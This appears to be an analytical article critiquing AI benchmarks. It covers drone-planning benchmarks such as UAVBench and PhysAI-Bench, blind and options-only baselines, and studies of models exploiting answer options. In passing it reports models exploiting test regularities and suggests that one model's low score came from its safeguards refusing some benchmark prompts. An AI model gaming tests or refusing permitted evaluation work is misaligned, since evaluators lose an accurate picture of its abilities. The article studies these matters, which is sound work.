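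Most of the security items must therefore be easy, and there are several possible reasons. The right response to a false GPS signal may be common knowledge, the distractors may be so reckless that nobody would choose them, or the wording of the correct option may give it away. Ferrag and colleagues favour a version of the first explanation, suggesting that the models' training data included many such scenarios. An options-only test would help tell these explanations apart, since a model that scores 80% without seeing the questions must be relying on the options.

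Neither the paper nor the repository's description reports such a test. Neither gives the distribution of the key letters, so the majority-answer baseline is unknown. Ferrag and colleagues chart the average length of the options by letter, but they don't compare the lengths of correct and wrong options, which would be more useful. They describe the leading models as "near-human" in several areas but don't report any human scores.

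Even if the security questions test real knowledge, they don't help much in determining which large model is best. GPT-5 Chat leads with 98.0%, and Gemma 3n, with 4 billion parameters, scores 95.0%. The 3-point difference is within the margin of error of about 3.6 points.

### What happens when a model writes the key

The meaning of a detail can change between UAVBench's machine-written scenarios, descriptions and questions, as it does in the repository's sample item. The scenario file records a motor failure with a severity of 0.8 as one of the faults affecting a six-rotor drone that is inspecting a harbour in fog. This becomes an 80% loss of "propulsion efficiency" in the description and a motor failure "reducing thrust by 80%" in the question.

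If one of six motors loses 80% of its thrust, the drone loses about 13% of the total and may be able to continue with care. If the whole drone loses 80%, as in the question, it can stay in the air only if its motors could originally lift five times its weight. Many inspection drones can lift only about twice their weight, so they would fall. The keyed answer is option G, which is to slow down, descend to 25 metres and steer around moving obstacles. That is sensible if only one motor is affected, but probably impossible if the whole drone has lost 80% of its thrust.

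The question asks which action "balances control, energy, and obstacle avoidance", and G is the only one of the seven options that mentions obstacles. A model could therefore pick G by matching words, without any reasoning about aerodynamics.

The scenario behind this item passed the automatic checks, which look for missing fields, waypoints outside the permitted area and similar errors. Its simulation lasts 24 seconds (1,200 steps of 0.02 seconds), yet the motor fails at 420 seconds. The checks require only that a fault doesn't occur before the start and isn't too severe, so they missed this. The item shows that a well-formed record can have a doubtful answer key, and that a model may lose a point despite reasoning correctly about the physics. One sample item can't establish how common such problems are.

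### PhysAI-Bench takes its keys from dialogues

Ferrag, Debbah and colleagues published PhysAI-Bench in September 2026. It has 10,178 items with four options each, which the researchers cut from existing mission dialogues. Each item presents the situation just before the drone acted. The researchers used the drone's next action as the key instead of asking a model for the right answer.

The dialogues come from an earlier project, *α³-Bench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2026), which generated more than 113,000 of them from UAVBench scenarios. In each one, a language model acts as the drone's controller and exchanges messages with a supervisor. It can also call tools, for instance to read the telemetry or set a waypoint, and send requests to other drones. The supervisor is always simulated, and a program produces the sensor readings. The "execution traces" from which PhysAI-Bench takes its decisions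 are therefore text records, and no aircraft flew.

Some statistics suggest that the dialogues follow a formula. All but two or three of the 113,475 dialogues contain a message to another drone or system, and the average is about two messages per dialogue. Yet UAVBench's scenarios include drones that fly alone. Ferrag and colleagues see the messages as evidence that the controllers use coordination strategically, but a prompt or template that asks for such messages would produce the same pattern. Telemetry reads make up 21% of all tool calls, or more than two per dialogue. If the controller habitually reads telemetry before setting a waypoint, reading telemetry becomes the correct answer in the key, even where setting the waypoint at once would be just as good.

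Ferrag and colleagues call the answer key in PhysAI-Bench a "trace-derived reference action" and acknowledge that it need not be the only valid decision or the best one. Their published procedure takes every turn in which the controller acted and does not require the mission to have succeeded, so a key may come from a flight that later failed.

Ambiguous items limit how high even a perfect planner can score. Suppose that in half the items one other option is as good as the key. The planner can't know which of the two the dialogue contains, so it matches the key on half of those items and scores 75% overall. If every item had two equally good options, it would score 50%. The best model in the test scored 52.0%. Ferrag and colleagues conclude that reliable decision-making remains a challenge for current models, but excellent models might also score 52% if the questions are ambiguous.

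### Safeguards in the construction

PhysAI-Bench is more careful than UAVBench in several respects. A language model writes the question and summarises the situation without seeing the controller's action or anything that came after it. It then writes a pool of possible actions, again without seeing the key. The program freezes both texts before a separate module adds the key, checks that it appears exactly once, and rejects alternatives that mean the same thing. A writer who knows the answer tends to make the distractors a little worse than the key, and this procedure removes that source of bias.

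It may introduce a different clue. The key comes from the old dialogue and the distractors from a newer model, so the key could differ in wording or level of detail. The module's plausibility checks might catch the worst cases. An options-only test would measure the effect, but Ferrag and colleagues report none.

The program also shuffles the options, which protects the ranking from position bias, a model's tendency to favour a letter. The key is A in 24.8% of the items, B in 25.0%, C in 25.3% and D in 24.9%, so always answering C would score 25.3%. The correct actions are less evenly spread by type, with 70.8% belonging to navigation and planning. If only one option in each item were of that type, always picking it would score 70.8%, far above any model, but this strategy would be no better than guessing if all four options usually are. The models' low scores suggest that it doesn't work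 well, though a baseline for it would have been easy to compute.

The benchmark did not test DeepSeek V4.1 or Qwen3.8-Max, the models that wrote its items. It did test older models from the same two families, which may share some of the item writers' preferences, but none of them ranked first.

Ferrag and colleagues ran the final test on 500 items from missions they had not used for tuning or prompt examples. Because several items can come from the same mission, they used a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole missions at random, with replacement, and recalculates the score each time. The middle 95% of these scores forms the interval. For GPT-5.3 Chat, the best model, it runs from 47.9% to 56.4%. The simple formula for 500 independent items gives 47.6% to 56.4%, so accounting for shared missions made hardly any difference here.

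| Model | Best score on the tuning items | Score on 500 new items | 95% interval | Chance-adjusted (new items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 66.7% | 52.0% | 47.9% to 56.4% | 36.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 70.5% | 49.1% | 45.1% to 53.3% | 32.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.5% | 46.1% | 41.9% to 50.4% | 28.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.6% | 44.8% | 40.4% to 49.2% | 26.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 45.5% | 41.4% | 37.2% to 45.8% | 21.9% |
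| Claude Fable 5 | 55.2% | 36.1% | 32.1% to 40.2% | 14.8% |
| Ministral 3B | 30.3% | 25.4% | 21.8% to 29.2% | 0.5% |

The intervals account for luck in the choice of missions, but they can hide other problems. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni averaged 27.9% over three runs, with an interval of 25.3% to 30.6% and a standard deviation between runs of 21.4 points. With that mean and spread, at least one run must have scored about 15.5% or lower, which is far below chance for 500 items. That run evidently had many unreadable replies. The interval does not reflect this because the bootstrap keeps the three runs of each mission together.

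### Tuning the prompt on 35 items

Before the final test, Ferrag and colleagues chose settings for each model. They tried prompts with zero, three or five worked examples, each at four temperatures, and ran each of the 12 combinations three times on 35 items. They kept the combination with the highest average score.

With only 35 items, one answer changes the score by 2.9 points, and the standard error at an accuracy of 50% is 8.5 points. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also tends to overstate accuracy. If all 12 combinations had a true accuracy of 50% and each were tested on its own sample of 35 items, the highest score would average about 64%, which is 1.63 standard errors above the true accuracy. In PhysAI-Bench, all the combinations faced the same 35 items, so their scores rise and fall together, which reduces the overstatement.

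Grok 4.5 fell 21.4 points, from 70.5% on the tuning items to 49.1% on the new ones. Ferrag and colleagues call this drop an "optimism gap" and use it to measure the bias from selecting settings. Judging by their data, selection seems to account for the smaller part of the drop. Grok averaged 63.9% on the tuning items across all 12 combinations of settings, so choosing the best one added about 6.6 points, little more than two questions. The other 14.8 points are the difference between that average and the chosen combination's score on the new items.

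The 35 items were probably easier. A gap of 14.8 points is about 1.75 standard errors for a sample of that size, so chance could explain it. Whoever selected the items may also have preferred clear cases. All 30 models in the results table did worse on the new items, but these drops aren't independent evidence, because every model answered the same 35 questions and an easy set would raise nearly all their scores. Models scoring close to the guessing rate had less room to fall, and IBM's Granite 4.0 H-Micro dropped by only 2.3 points.

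Some models also seem to have answered two fewer tuning items than others, a discrepancy that is unexplained. Gemma 4 31B got 66.67% in all three runs, which is 22 out of 33 and can't be a score out of 35. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 68.57%, which is 24 out of 35. This is another reason not to compare the models on this stage.

The worked examples may have taught the models more about the test than about flying. Kimi K2.5 improved by 166% with examples in the prompt, and Ferrag and colleagues attribute such gains to learning from context. But under its worst settings the model averaged exactly 0% over three runs, which is again lower than guessing would produce. Some of its improvement probably came from learning to reply with a single letter. Examples can also show which kinds of action the dialogues usually contain, which would raise agreement with the key without improving a model's judgement.

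### Why Claude Fable 5 came 24th

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was among the most capable models available at the time, yet it scored 36.1%, below the small Ministral 8B and 23 places behind GPT-5.3 Chat. The 5.3-point gap to Ministral 8B could be chance, since the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points if the results are independent. Chance can't easily explain the 8.7-point gap to Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model from the same company, or the 15.9-point gap to the top score.

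Refusals are one possible explanation for Fable 5's score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an earlier DeepLearning.AI article, reports that several independent testers could not fully evaluate the model because its safeguards made it refuse some prompts or pass them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. To score as it did while otherwise matching GPT-5.3 Chat, Fable would have had to refuse about 31% of the questions. Ferrag and colleagues report that the program could read every reply from most models in the tuning stage, and they don't list Fable among the exceptions. They give no parsing rates for the final test, but Fable's score fell 19.2 points between the two stages, similar to other strong models' drops, which suggests that nothing new went wrong in the final test. Passing a prompt to Opus 4.8 would still produce an answer letter, and probably a well-chosen one.

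Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* makes it less likely that Fable is just bad at operating drones. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, set 15 models five tasks that a drone needs in order to find and follow a person in an office, such as working out its own position and planning a route between rooms. Fable 5 did best. In its best runs, it matched or beat a reference solution built by people with the help of coding agents on four of the five tasks, and on average it did so on three. The models it outperformed included GPT-5.2, a chat version of which came second on PhysAI-Bench.

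This evidence has limits. Anthropic was reporting on its own model, although Andon Labs designed and ran the tests and did not share them with Anthropic. The models wrote software for the drone, which is a different skill from choosing the drone's next action from four options. And on a real drone, Fable mistook a wall for a doorway and could not fly from room to room on its own. Still, the model that led at building a working controller ranked near the bottom at predicting what a simulated controller had done.

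Requiring a one-letter reply may also have affected models unequally. In the tuning stage, Qwen3.7-Max produced an average of 839 tokens per item, most of them presumably reasoning, while Nous Hermes 3 405B produced one. If Fable answered without reasoning first, its score may understate its ability. But Qwen3.7-Max scored only 2.6 points higher than Hermes 3 on the final test, so longer replies seem to have helped little, if at all.

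The answer key is the most plausible remaining explanation. If Fable chose reasonable actions that the dialogue's controller did not take, every one of them would be scored as wrong. No one has published a direct test of this. Researchers could show drone operators both actions for each item where Fable's answer differed from the key, without revealing the source of either, and ask which they would choose.

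### Who checked the items

Ferrag and colleagues call both the 35 tuning items and the 500 final items "human-verified", and a diagram of their method mentions expert review. They don't say who the reviewers were, how many looked at each item, what they checked, how often they agreed or how many items they rejected. The same is true of UAVBench's validated set of 2,000. "Verified" could mean that a drone pilot solved every item independently, or that a member of the team read through the list and found no obvious errors.

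A PhysAI-Bench reviewer who sees the key and its rationale may accept the key without noticing that another option is equally reasonable. Having several operators answer without seeing the key would be a stronger check. If they agree with one another but not with the key, the key is probably wrong. If they disagree among themselves, the item has no single answer and should be removed. Their average score on the remaining items would show what a good human result looks like.

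Other drone benchmarks provide some of this. For *MM-UAVBench*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) annotated 16 of the 19 tasks by hand and derived the other three from manual labels using fixed rules, producing 5,702 items about real drone images and video. *AirCopBench*, which tests how well models combine the views of several drones, compares models with random guessing and with people. Human labels can be wrong too, but when they concern what is visible in an image, a second person can check them against the image. To check a key in PhysAI-Bench, a reviewer has to judge whether a simulated controller made a good decision, and the dialogue alone may not contain enough information for that.

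## What models can answer without the image or the question

To find out how much of a benchmark score depends on the image or video, researchers withhold it and measure how often the model still answers correctly. In a blind test, the model gets only the question and the answer options. In an options-only test, researchers withhold the question too. Text-only benchmarks such as UAVBench have no image to withhold, so only the options-only test applies to them.

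*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways, apart from luck, that a model can answer correctly without seeing the image or video. It can use knowledge from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. For example, it can estimate the height of a refrigerator in a video because refrigerators have typical heights. It can also use regularities in the test. Over half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2", so a model that always answers "2" will do well on them without counting anything.

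Answer options can also leak information. The invented drone question offered 3, 12, 15 and 18 minutes. Since 15 − 3 is 12 and 15 + 3 is 18, a model that saw only these numbers could infer that the answer is either the difference or the sum, which would raise its chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%. This clue is hard to avoid because distractors that match likely mistakes reuse the numbers from the correct calculation.

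### The blindfold baselines of 2018

Blind tests of embodied questions began with Embodied Question Answering, the 2018 task in which an agent explores a simulated house to find an answer. Its makers had tried to prevent guessing by excluding questions with overly predictable answers. *Blindfold Baselines for Embodied QA* (Anand, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2018) tested simple models that received only the question. These models beat most existing systems or came close to them. Anand and colleagues concluded that the existing systems could not convincingly use what they saw to answer questions, although they could move towards the right object to some extent.

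A later comparison, *Revisiting EmbodiedQA* (2019), found that the blindfold model had the highest answer accuracy of all the methods it covered. The model used only the words in the question, ignoring their order, and its navigation was no better than random. The paper argues that the other systems' much better navigation makes their answers more credible. Better navigation is weak evidence for this, because an agent can walk to the right object and still give the answer that was most common in training.

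### Training a model on the test itself

A blind test shows what a model can already answer without looking, but not what it could learn to answer from patterns in the test. Brown and colleagues designed the Test-set Stress-Test to measure the second quantity. It has six steps:

1. Remove the images and videos, and keep the questions and options.
2. Divide the questions at random into five equal parts.
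3. Train a small text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions and correct answers in four of the parts.
4. Score it on the fifth part, which it has not seen.
5. Repeat until every part has been the unseen one, and average the scores.
6. Subtract the score that the same model gets without this training.

Suppose a test has 100 counting questions with answers from 2 to 6, and 60 of the answers are "2". An untrained model that spreads its guesses evenly over the five numbers is right 20% of the time. After training on 80 of the questions, it can learn to answer "2" every time, which will get about 60% of the remaining 20 right. The 40-point gain comes entirely from the uneven distribution of answers.

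Brown and colleagues score a multiple-choice question by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and a numerical question by a measure that gives partial credit for close estimates. The procedure takes about 36 minutes for VSI-Bench on a single processor. They also applied it to four other benchmarks: CV-Bench, which covers counting, spatial relations, depth and distance in images; VideoMME, which covers video in general; MMMU, which has expert-level questions from many academic subjects; and MMStar, whose makers had already excluded questions that language models could answer without the image.

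| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple-choice questions only | 25.5 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| VSI-Bench, numerical questions only | 24.0 | 46.0 | 21.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Gains may differ from the displayed scores by 0.1 because of rounding.

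The two sets with large gains, VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, both use templates, which repeat whatever patterns the underlying scenes contain. In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are closer in 60 of 64 cases, and a bookcase is closer in none of 42.

VSI-Bench's numerical questions gained more than its multiple-choice questions, so the multiple-choice format does not cause these patterns.

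An ordinary blind test would not have shown the difference between VSI-Bench and MMStar. The untrained model scored about 25% on the multiple-choice questions in each, the score expected from random guessing. After training, its score rose more than twice as much on VSI-Bench as on MMStar.

### Why a high blind score on MMMU means something else

GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, but only 34.0% of VSI-Bench's without the videos. Most of its success on MMMU must come from what it learned in pretraining, because training Qwen2-7B on four fifths of the benchmark didn't help it answer the remaining fifth, so knowing the answers to some questions is little help with others. LLaVA-OneVision models' scores without the visual input also rise with model size on MMMU but stay flat on VSI-Bench, which fits this explanation because larger models generally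 know more. The higher score on MMMU therefore isn't enough to show that it is the more flawed test.

The stress test can't show whether GPT-4o knew the subject or had memorised the questions, because neither would help a different model learn from the other questions. The gain on MMMU also depends on the measure. When Brown and colleagues counted correct answers instead of averaging probabilities, the gain was 5.4 points, about the same as on MMStar.

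Test writers can remove a regularity by varying the answers, for instance by including more rooms with three or five chairs. To stop a model from using general knowledge, they have to write questions it can't answer that way, such as one about the height of an unusually small refrigerator.

Some questions can be answered either from knowledge gained in pretraining or from patterns in the test itself. Brown and colleagues also ran a random forest, a simple statistical program with no knowledge of the world, on VSI-Bench's questions about object size. It scored 61.4%, against 29.9% for a baseline that relies on the most frequent answers, and almost all of its predictions rested on the average size of each type of object in the training questions. Dishwashers in the set, for example, average 90.4 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm. A language model may already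 know this typical size from pretraining.

Whether such knowledge should count depends on what the score is meant to show, as with converting units in a flight test. Knowing typical sizes helps a household robot, which will usually be right to assume that a dishwasher is about 90 cm tall, but it should not raise a score for measuring objects by sight. Relying on typical sizes is also most likely to cause an error when measuring matters most, such as when a robot has to fit an unusually sized appliance through a gap.

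### How training data passes on the patterns

The stress test trains models on test answers, which developers don't normally do, so Brown and colleagues also tested the effect of training on similar questions. They used VSI-Bench's templates to make 10,000 new questions about different rooms and trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that takes video, on those. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without it, from 25.9 to 44.7. Someone who saw only the score with video would probably have concluded that the model had become much better at judging space.

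Many of the models that do best on VSI-Bench are now trained on spatial questions. Cambrian-S, built for spatial reasoning in video, scores 66.1% with the video and 46.9% without it. SenseNova-SI, trained on millions of spatial examples, scores 68.8%. Measuring how much of that score depends on the video would require testing the same model without it.

### Pruning VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues then removed the questions that seemed easiest to answer blind. They wrote a filter by hand for each question type, and each filter used only statistics about the answers. For example, the filter for size questions measured how close an object's size was to the average for its type. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%, and the remaining 2,362 form a separate benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased.

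On the smaller set, the blind score of the specially trained LLaVA-Video-7B fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. Some of the drop in the blind score is expected because the filters target predictable answers, so the gap between the two scores is better evidence. That gap widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing 54% of the questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. For Cambrian-S, the gap widened from 19.2 to 26.0 points. For five other models, whose blind scores started lower, the change in the gap ranged from −0.5 to 2.2 points.

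Pruning did not remove all the patterns. Even on VSI-Bench-Debiased, training on 10,000 similar questions raised LLaVA-Video-7B's blind score by 11.7 points and its score with video by 17.4. An automatic version of the pruning, which removes questions in batches and retests the rest after each batch, widened the gap between blind and video scores less than the hand-written filters did, to 14.1–14.7 points.

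The filters also changed what the benchmark covers. They removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones, so a score on the pruned set isn't comparable with one on the original. The remaining objects are also less typical in size than those in real homes. A model that sensibly combines what it sees with what it knows about usual sizes, such as that of a dishwasher, will do worse on them than it would in most kitchens.

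Brown and colleagues state several other limits:

- Random splitting can put questions about the same room in both the training part and the unseen part. Keeping each room's questions together lowered the gain on VSI-Bench from 17.9 to 17.0 points, and the random forest's score from 43.0% to 38.8%.
- The gain on CV-Bench varied from about 13 to 18 points when they repeated the test or divided the questions differently.
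- The language model and the random forest flagged largely different questions. Of the 1,132 that at least one of them would remove, they agreed on 68.
- They did not repeat the stress test on VSI-Bench-Debiased, and removing questions can create new patterns.
- A small gain is only a lower bound, since a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed.

### The same question in two places

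*Grounded, or a Good Guesser?* (Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark designed to prevent models from answering correctly without seeing the environment. PQB-EQA (PQB stands for "per-question balanced") pairs every question with two environments that call for different answers. For example, one environment has cobwebs on the houses to the southwest, and the other has none.

Earlier sets balanced their answers across the whole test, for instance by including as many "yes" as "no" answers. Shelton and colleagues explain why that isn't enough. If every environment contains dogs and none contains cats, a set with equal numbers of questions about dogs and cats has balanced answers, but a model can still get them all right by saying "yes" to dogs and "no" to cats.

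Per-question balancing uses each question twice, with a different correct answer each time. A blind model receives exactly the same text both times, so if it gives the same answer twice, it is right once and wrong once. It then scores exactly 50%, regardless of how much it knows about the world or how long it has trained on similar questions.

PQB-EQA has 424 combinations of question, environment and answer, set in the video game Minecraft. The questions come from conversations between paid players, and each has two options, which are correct in different environments. Without screenshots, GPT-4o scored 50.7%, or about 215 correct answers, compared with 212 for always giving the same answer to the same question. With screenshots recorded by people who had walked around and found the answers, it scored 82.7%, or 65.4% after adjustment for chance. This gain of 32 points compares with 1.8 on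 the original Embodied Question Answering set and 6.3 on a newer one, A-EQA. The comparison is rough because the older results used other models and, for A-EQA, a different kind of score.

The result shows that GPT-4o needed the screenshots, but not that it could have found the answers by itself. People took an average of 279 actions per question, and only three recordings required no action. GPT-4o took no actions, because the human players had already chosen where to go and what to look at. Shelton and colleagues acknowledge this limit and plan to test agents that choose their own actions.

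The length of a recording could also be a clue to the answer. In the cobweb example, the player who found cobwebs did so quickly, while the one who found none had to search a house first. If "no" usually takes longer to establish than "yes", a model could get some answers right from the length alone. Testing a program that guesses only from the number of screenshots would show whether this works.

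Per-question balancing also takes a lot of work, because each question needs two environments that fit it. This is manageable in Minecraft, where researchers can build what they need, but harder with photographs or flight recordings. Because each question is used twice, 424 combinations contain only 212 different questions.

### Blind scores in the benchmarks of 2026

*SAW-Bench* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) has 2,071 multiple-choice questions about 786 videos that people recorded with camera glasses while walking. The questions concern the wearer's position and movement, such as the shape of the route or how to get back to the start. GPT-5.2 scored 31.3% without the video and 41.0% with it. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 53.9% with the video, and people scored 91.6%.

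GPT-5.2's blind score is only 3.8 points above the chance level that Li and colleagues report, but this small difference hides larger ones:

| Task | Reported chance level | GPT-5.2 blind | GPT-5.2 with video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one's own position | 34.0% | 38.0% | 45.5% |
| Relative direction | 25.9% | 23.0% | 25.8% |
| Shape of the route | 21.4% | 36.6% | 50.6% |
| Planning the way back | 27.5% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
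| Remembering changes in a scene | 28.0% | 38.0% | 63.0% |
| Judging whether an action is possible | 56.2% | 54.3% | 63.0% |

On route shape, GPT-5.2 scored 15 points above chance without seeing the route, and it also beat the majority-answer baseline of 27.1%. With about 546 questions, luck can't explain the difference. Something in the wording of the questions or options, or in the kinds of route people usually walk, must have helped. On relative direction, the largest task, GPT-5.2 did no better than chance even with the video.

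The reported chance levels are uncertain. If every question has at least two options, random guessing scores at most 50% on average, so the 56.2% in the last row must come from a single run of random guesses.

*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) tests whether models can plan physical tasks from video. Without the video, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 23.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 22.0% on its six multiple-choice tasks, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Over all 12 tasks, including those with written answers, removing the video lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 37.0 to 20.1. Text derived from the video was also removed, so the drop reflects the loss of both. Some questions still contained useful information about the goal or the action.

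A model can also get the right answer from its place in the list. In another 2026 experiment, researchers showed models pictures of objects made of 10 to 15 cubes and asked how many cubes there were. As a control, they offered five options and always put the correct number third. Gemma4-31B, an open model from Google, scored 100% without any images by choosing the third option every time. With the images, open models scored 39 points higher on average in this format than when they had to produce the number themselves. Even without options to choose from, models can get some questions right by repeating one number. When asked without images how many floors of an object were visible, three models answered "3" every time and were right in 43% of cases.

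### Open answers and the instruction not to guess

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 522 questions about things that an image or video implies but doesn't show, such as whether a car would fit into a parking space. Models write their own answers instead of choosing from options, and a second model checks the answers against a list of required points. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the images and videos and 6.6% without them. People scored 93.1%.

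GPT-6 Astra's blind score of 6.6% is low partly because the open format gave it no list of answers to choose from. But the instructions for the blind run also told the model to say so if it lacked information and "do not guess", whereas Shelton and colleagues told GPT-4o to guess when unsure. A model that followed the instruction not to guess perfectly would score close to zero on any benchmark, even one full of clues, so GPT-6 Astra might have scored higher if asked for its best guess.

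Some of the blind answers that passed were to open questions that still contained their own options. One question asked whether a rower had passed in front of or behind another boat. The model correctly answered "behind" on one attempt, then changed its answer on the next two. Another question asked what had created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing. The model correctly suggested a flood or debris flow, which the words "muddy channel" and "rescue workers" already imply, but invented torn-away banks and broken logs as visible evidence. The model passed 67 questions at least once, but only four on all three attempts. Guo and colleagues reasonably interpret most of the passes as guesses.

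Guo and colleagues also rejected about 85% of the questions their writers produced, often because the answer was plainly visible or reviewers disagreed about it. Separating the effect of the format from the effects of this selection and the instruction not to guess would require a multiple-choice version of the same questions.

### The missing blind score for ERQA-Plus

The best result on ERQA-Plus is 83.4%, from Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, but Yang and Fernando report neither a blind score nor an options-only score. They tried to prevent shortcuts by telling GPT-4o to keep visual cues out of the questions and having Gemini 3 Pro check whether each item required real reasoning about the image or could be solved through language biases. But Gemini was given the image and the answer key, so this check didn't test whether it could answer the questions blind. Its quality scores also correlated only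 moderately with those of people, at 0.42.

The published examples suggest that a model that can't see the image would get some items right and others wrong. One item asks which object is likely to be used for filtering water and offers two taps, a handle and a sponge. The model can rule out the handle and the sponge, which raises its chance of guessing correctly to 50%. Another asks about the purpose of an area where a van is standing. The model would probably choose the parking lot, but the van is indoors in a lounge.

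Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking scored 88.5% on questions about the purpose of objects and places, where general knowledge should help, and 80.7% on spatial reasoning. Prior knowledge could explain the difference, but so could harder spatial questions. Running the same prompts without the images would help settle this and require no new data. Without that test, the model's 83.4% score shows that it usually agrees with the answer key, but not how much it relies on the images.

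### What blind scores fail to prove

A high blind score shows that clues exist, but a model that has the image may not use them. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes this distinction for models that look for errors in the records of AI agents. It tests whether a model uses a clue by moving the clue and leaving the error in place. If the model's answer moves with the clue, the model is following the clue. The same method would work for VSI-Bench, for instance with a room that has four chairs instead of two.

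The difference between a model's scores with and without images is the images' net effect on its accuracy, not the share of questions on which it used them. Suppose a model scores 40% without images and 60% with them. The images may have helped it on 20% of the questions, or they may have helped on 30% and misled it on 10%. To find out which, testers need the model's answers to every question both with and without the image.

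A low blind score has more possible explanations than a high one. The model may have refused to guess, or the scoring program may have failed to read its replies. In Brown and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o, replies without a readable option counted as wrong, and most were refusals. The model may also have lacked training on similar questions, as VSI-Bench and MMStar illustrate.

Testing what a model can answer from the text alone requires removing the whole image. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) removed only part of it. The paper tested models on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a picture. When it dropped 75% of the image tokens, the pieces into which a model divides a picture, the accuracy of two models fell by only about 3%. The paper presents this as evidence that the task doesn't need vision. But the remaining tokens came from random places across the whole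 picture, and they may still have shown enough of an object to identify it.

Clues that appear only when the model has the whole input are the hardest to detect. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, found such clues in a language task where a program decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. In one group of their examples, the second sentence says that a child is crying. This follows from some first sentences and contradicts others, so it doesn't give the answer by itself. But when the first sentence mentions a camera, the answer is always "contradiction", presumably because people smile for cameras. A program could learn this combination without understanding either sentence, and a test that withheld the first sentence would not reveal it. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find such weaknesses,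 likewise warns that a score near chance on part of the input doesn't guarantee that the data has no clues.

The same problem can affect questions about images. A test might show 200 aerial photographs and ask whether a drone can land safely at each site, with "yes" the correct answer for half of them. If all the safe sites were photographed in sunshine and all the unsafe ones in fog, a model without access to the images would score 50%, as expected from guessing. A model that could only tell bright pictures from grey ones would score 100%, but it would also call a site with a power line safe if the photograph were sunny.

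## What happens when the options are removed, reordered or rewritten

A blind test removes the image but keeps the answer format. In other experiments, researchers leave the question intact and remove the options, reorder them or replace the distractors, then check whether the model's accuracy changes.

### Reasoning before and after seeing the options

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared multiple-choice and open versions of the same questions, using 27 models and 15 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and economics. Four of their conditions matter most here:

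| Condition | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Options from the start | Reads the question and options, reasons, then picks a letter |
| No options | Reads the question, reasons, then writes its own answer |
| Options after reasoning | Reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and picks a letter at once |
| Options only | Reads the options without the question, reasons, then picks a letter |

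A model that sees the options from the start can work backwards. On the drone question, it can multiply each listed time by 240 watts and pick the one that leaves 12 Wh in the battery, which is twelve minutes (48 Wh used). In the third condition, the options appear only after the reasoning, so the model first has to find its own method. This condition doesn't work properly for most reasoning models, because they always write out their reasoning before answering and so start reasoning again when they see the options.

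Raman and colleagues define exploitation as the part of a multiple-choice score that neither open-answer ability nor random guessing explains. If a model's accuracy is *a* with *k* options from the start and *f* with no options, its exploitation is

*E* = (*a* − 1/*k*) − *f* × (*k* − 1)/*k*.

This equals *a* − [*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*]. The bracketed term is the expected score of a model that solves a share *f* of the questions and guesses at random on the rest, the same assumption behind the chance-adjusted score. A model that solves 60% of the open questions should get 70% with four options. If it gets 90%, its exploitation is 20 points.

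Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options from the start than when they had none, and Raman and colleagues report an even larger difference for reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 must be an exception, because it scored 77.3% without options and so could gain at most 22.7 points. With four options, its exploitation could not exceed 17 points. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with the options, which is so close to the maximum that it is hard to tell how much the best ones exploit them. The three reasoning models that exploited the options most each had fewer than 14 billion parameters.

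A reasoning model answered some questions correctly with the options but incorrectly without them. Only about 23% of these cases involved the model calculating a slightly wrong answer and picking the nearest option.

Strict grading may account for some of the rest. A program, not a language model, graded the open answers, and it rounded the correct number to as many significant figures as the model gave. A model that answered the waterfall problem with 0.4907 metres per second would therefore be wrong if the stored answer were 0.491, although 0.4907 is more precise. With options, the same model would pick 0.491 and get the point. Raman and colleagues excluded questions whose correct answers the program couldn't read, but the program could still misjudge a model's reply. The 30 to 40 points probably overestimate what models gain by reasoning over the options.

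When models reasoned only before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good indicator of their open-answer performance. Raman and colleagues therefore recommend separating reasoning from answer selection and reporting a score for each.

They also tested what happens when the right answer is missing. In each four-option question, they replaced one option with a statement that no other option was correct. The replaced option was the right answer in a quarter of the questions and a wrong answer in the rest. Most models lost between 2 and 15 points, even though they had reasoned about the question before seeing the options. When the statement was true, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose it only 58% of the time. A drone's planner might similarly need to reject every action on its menu if all of them were unsafe.

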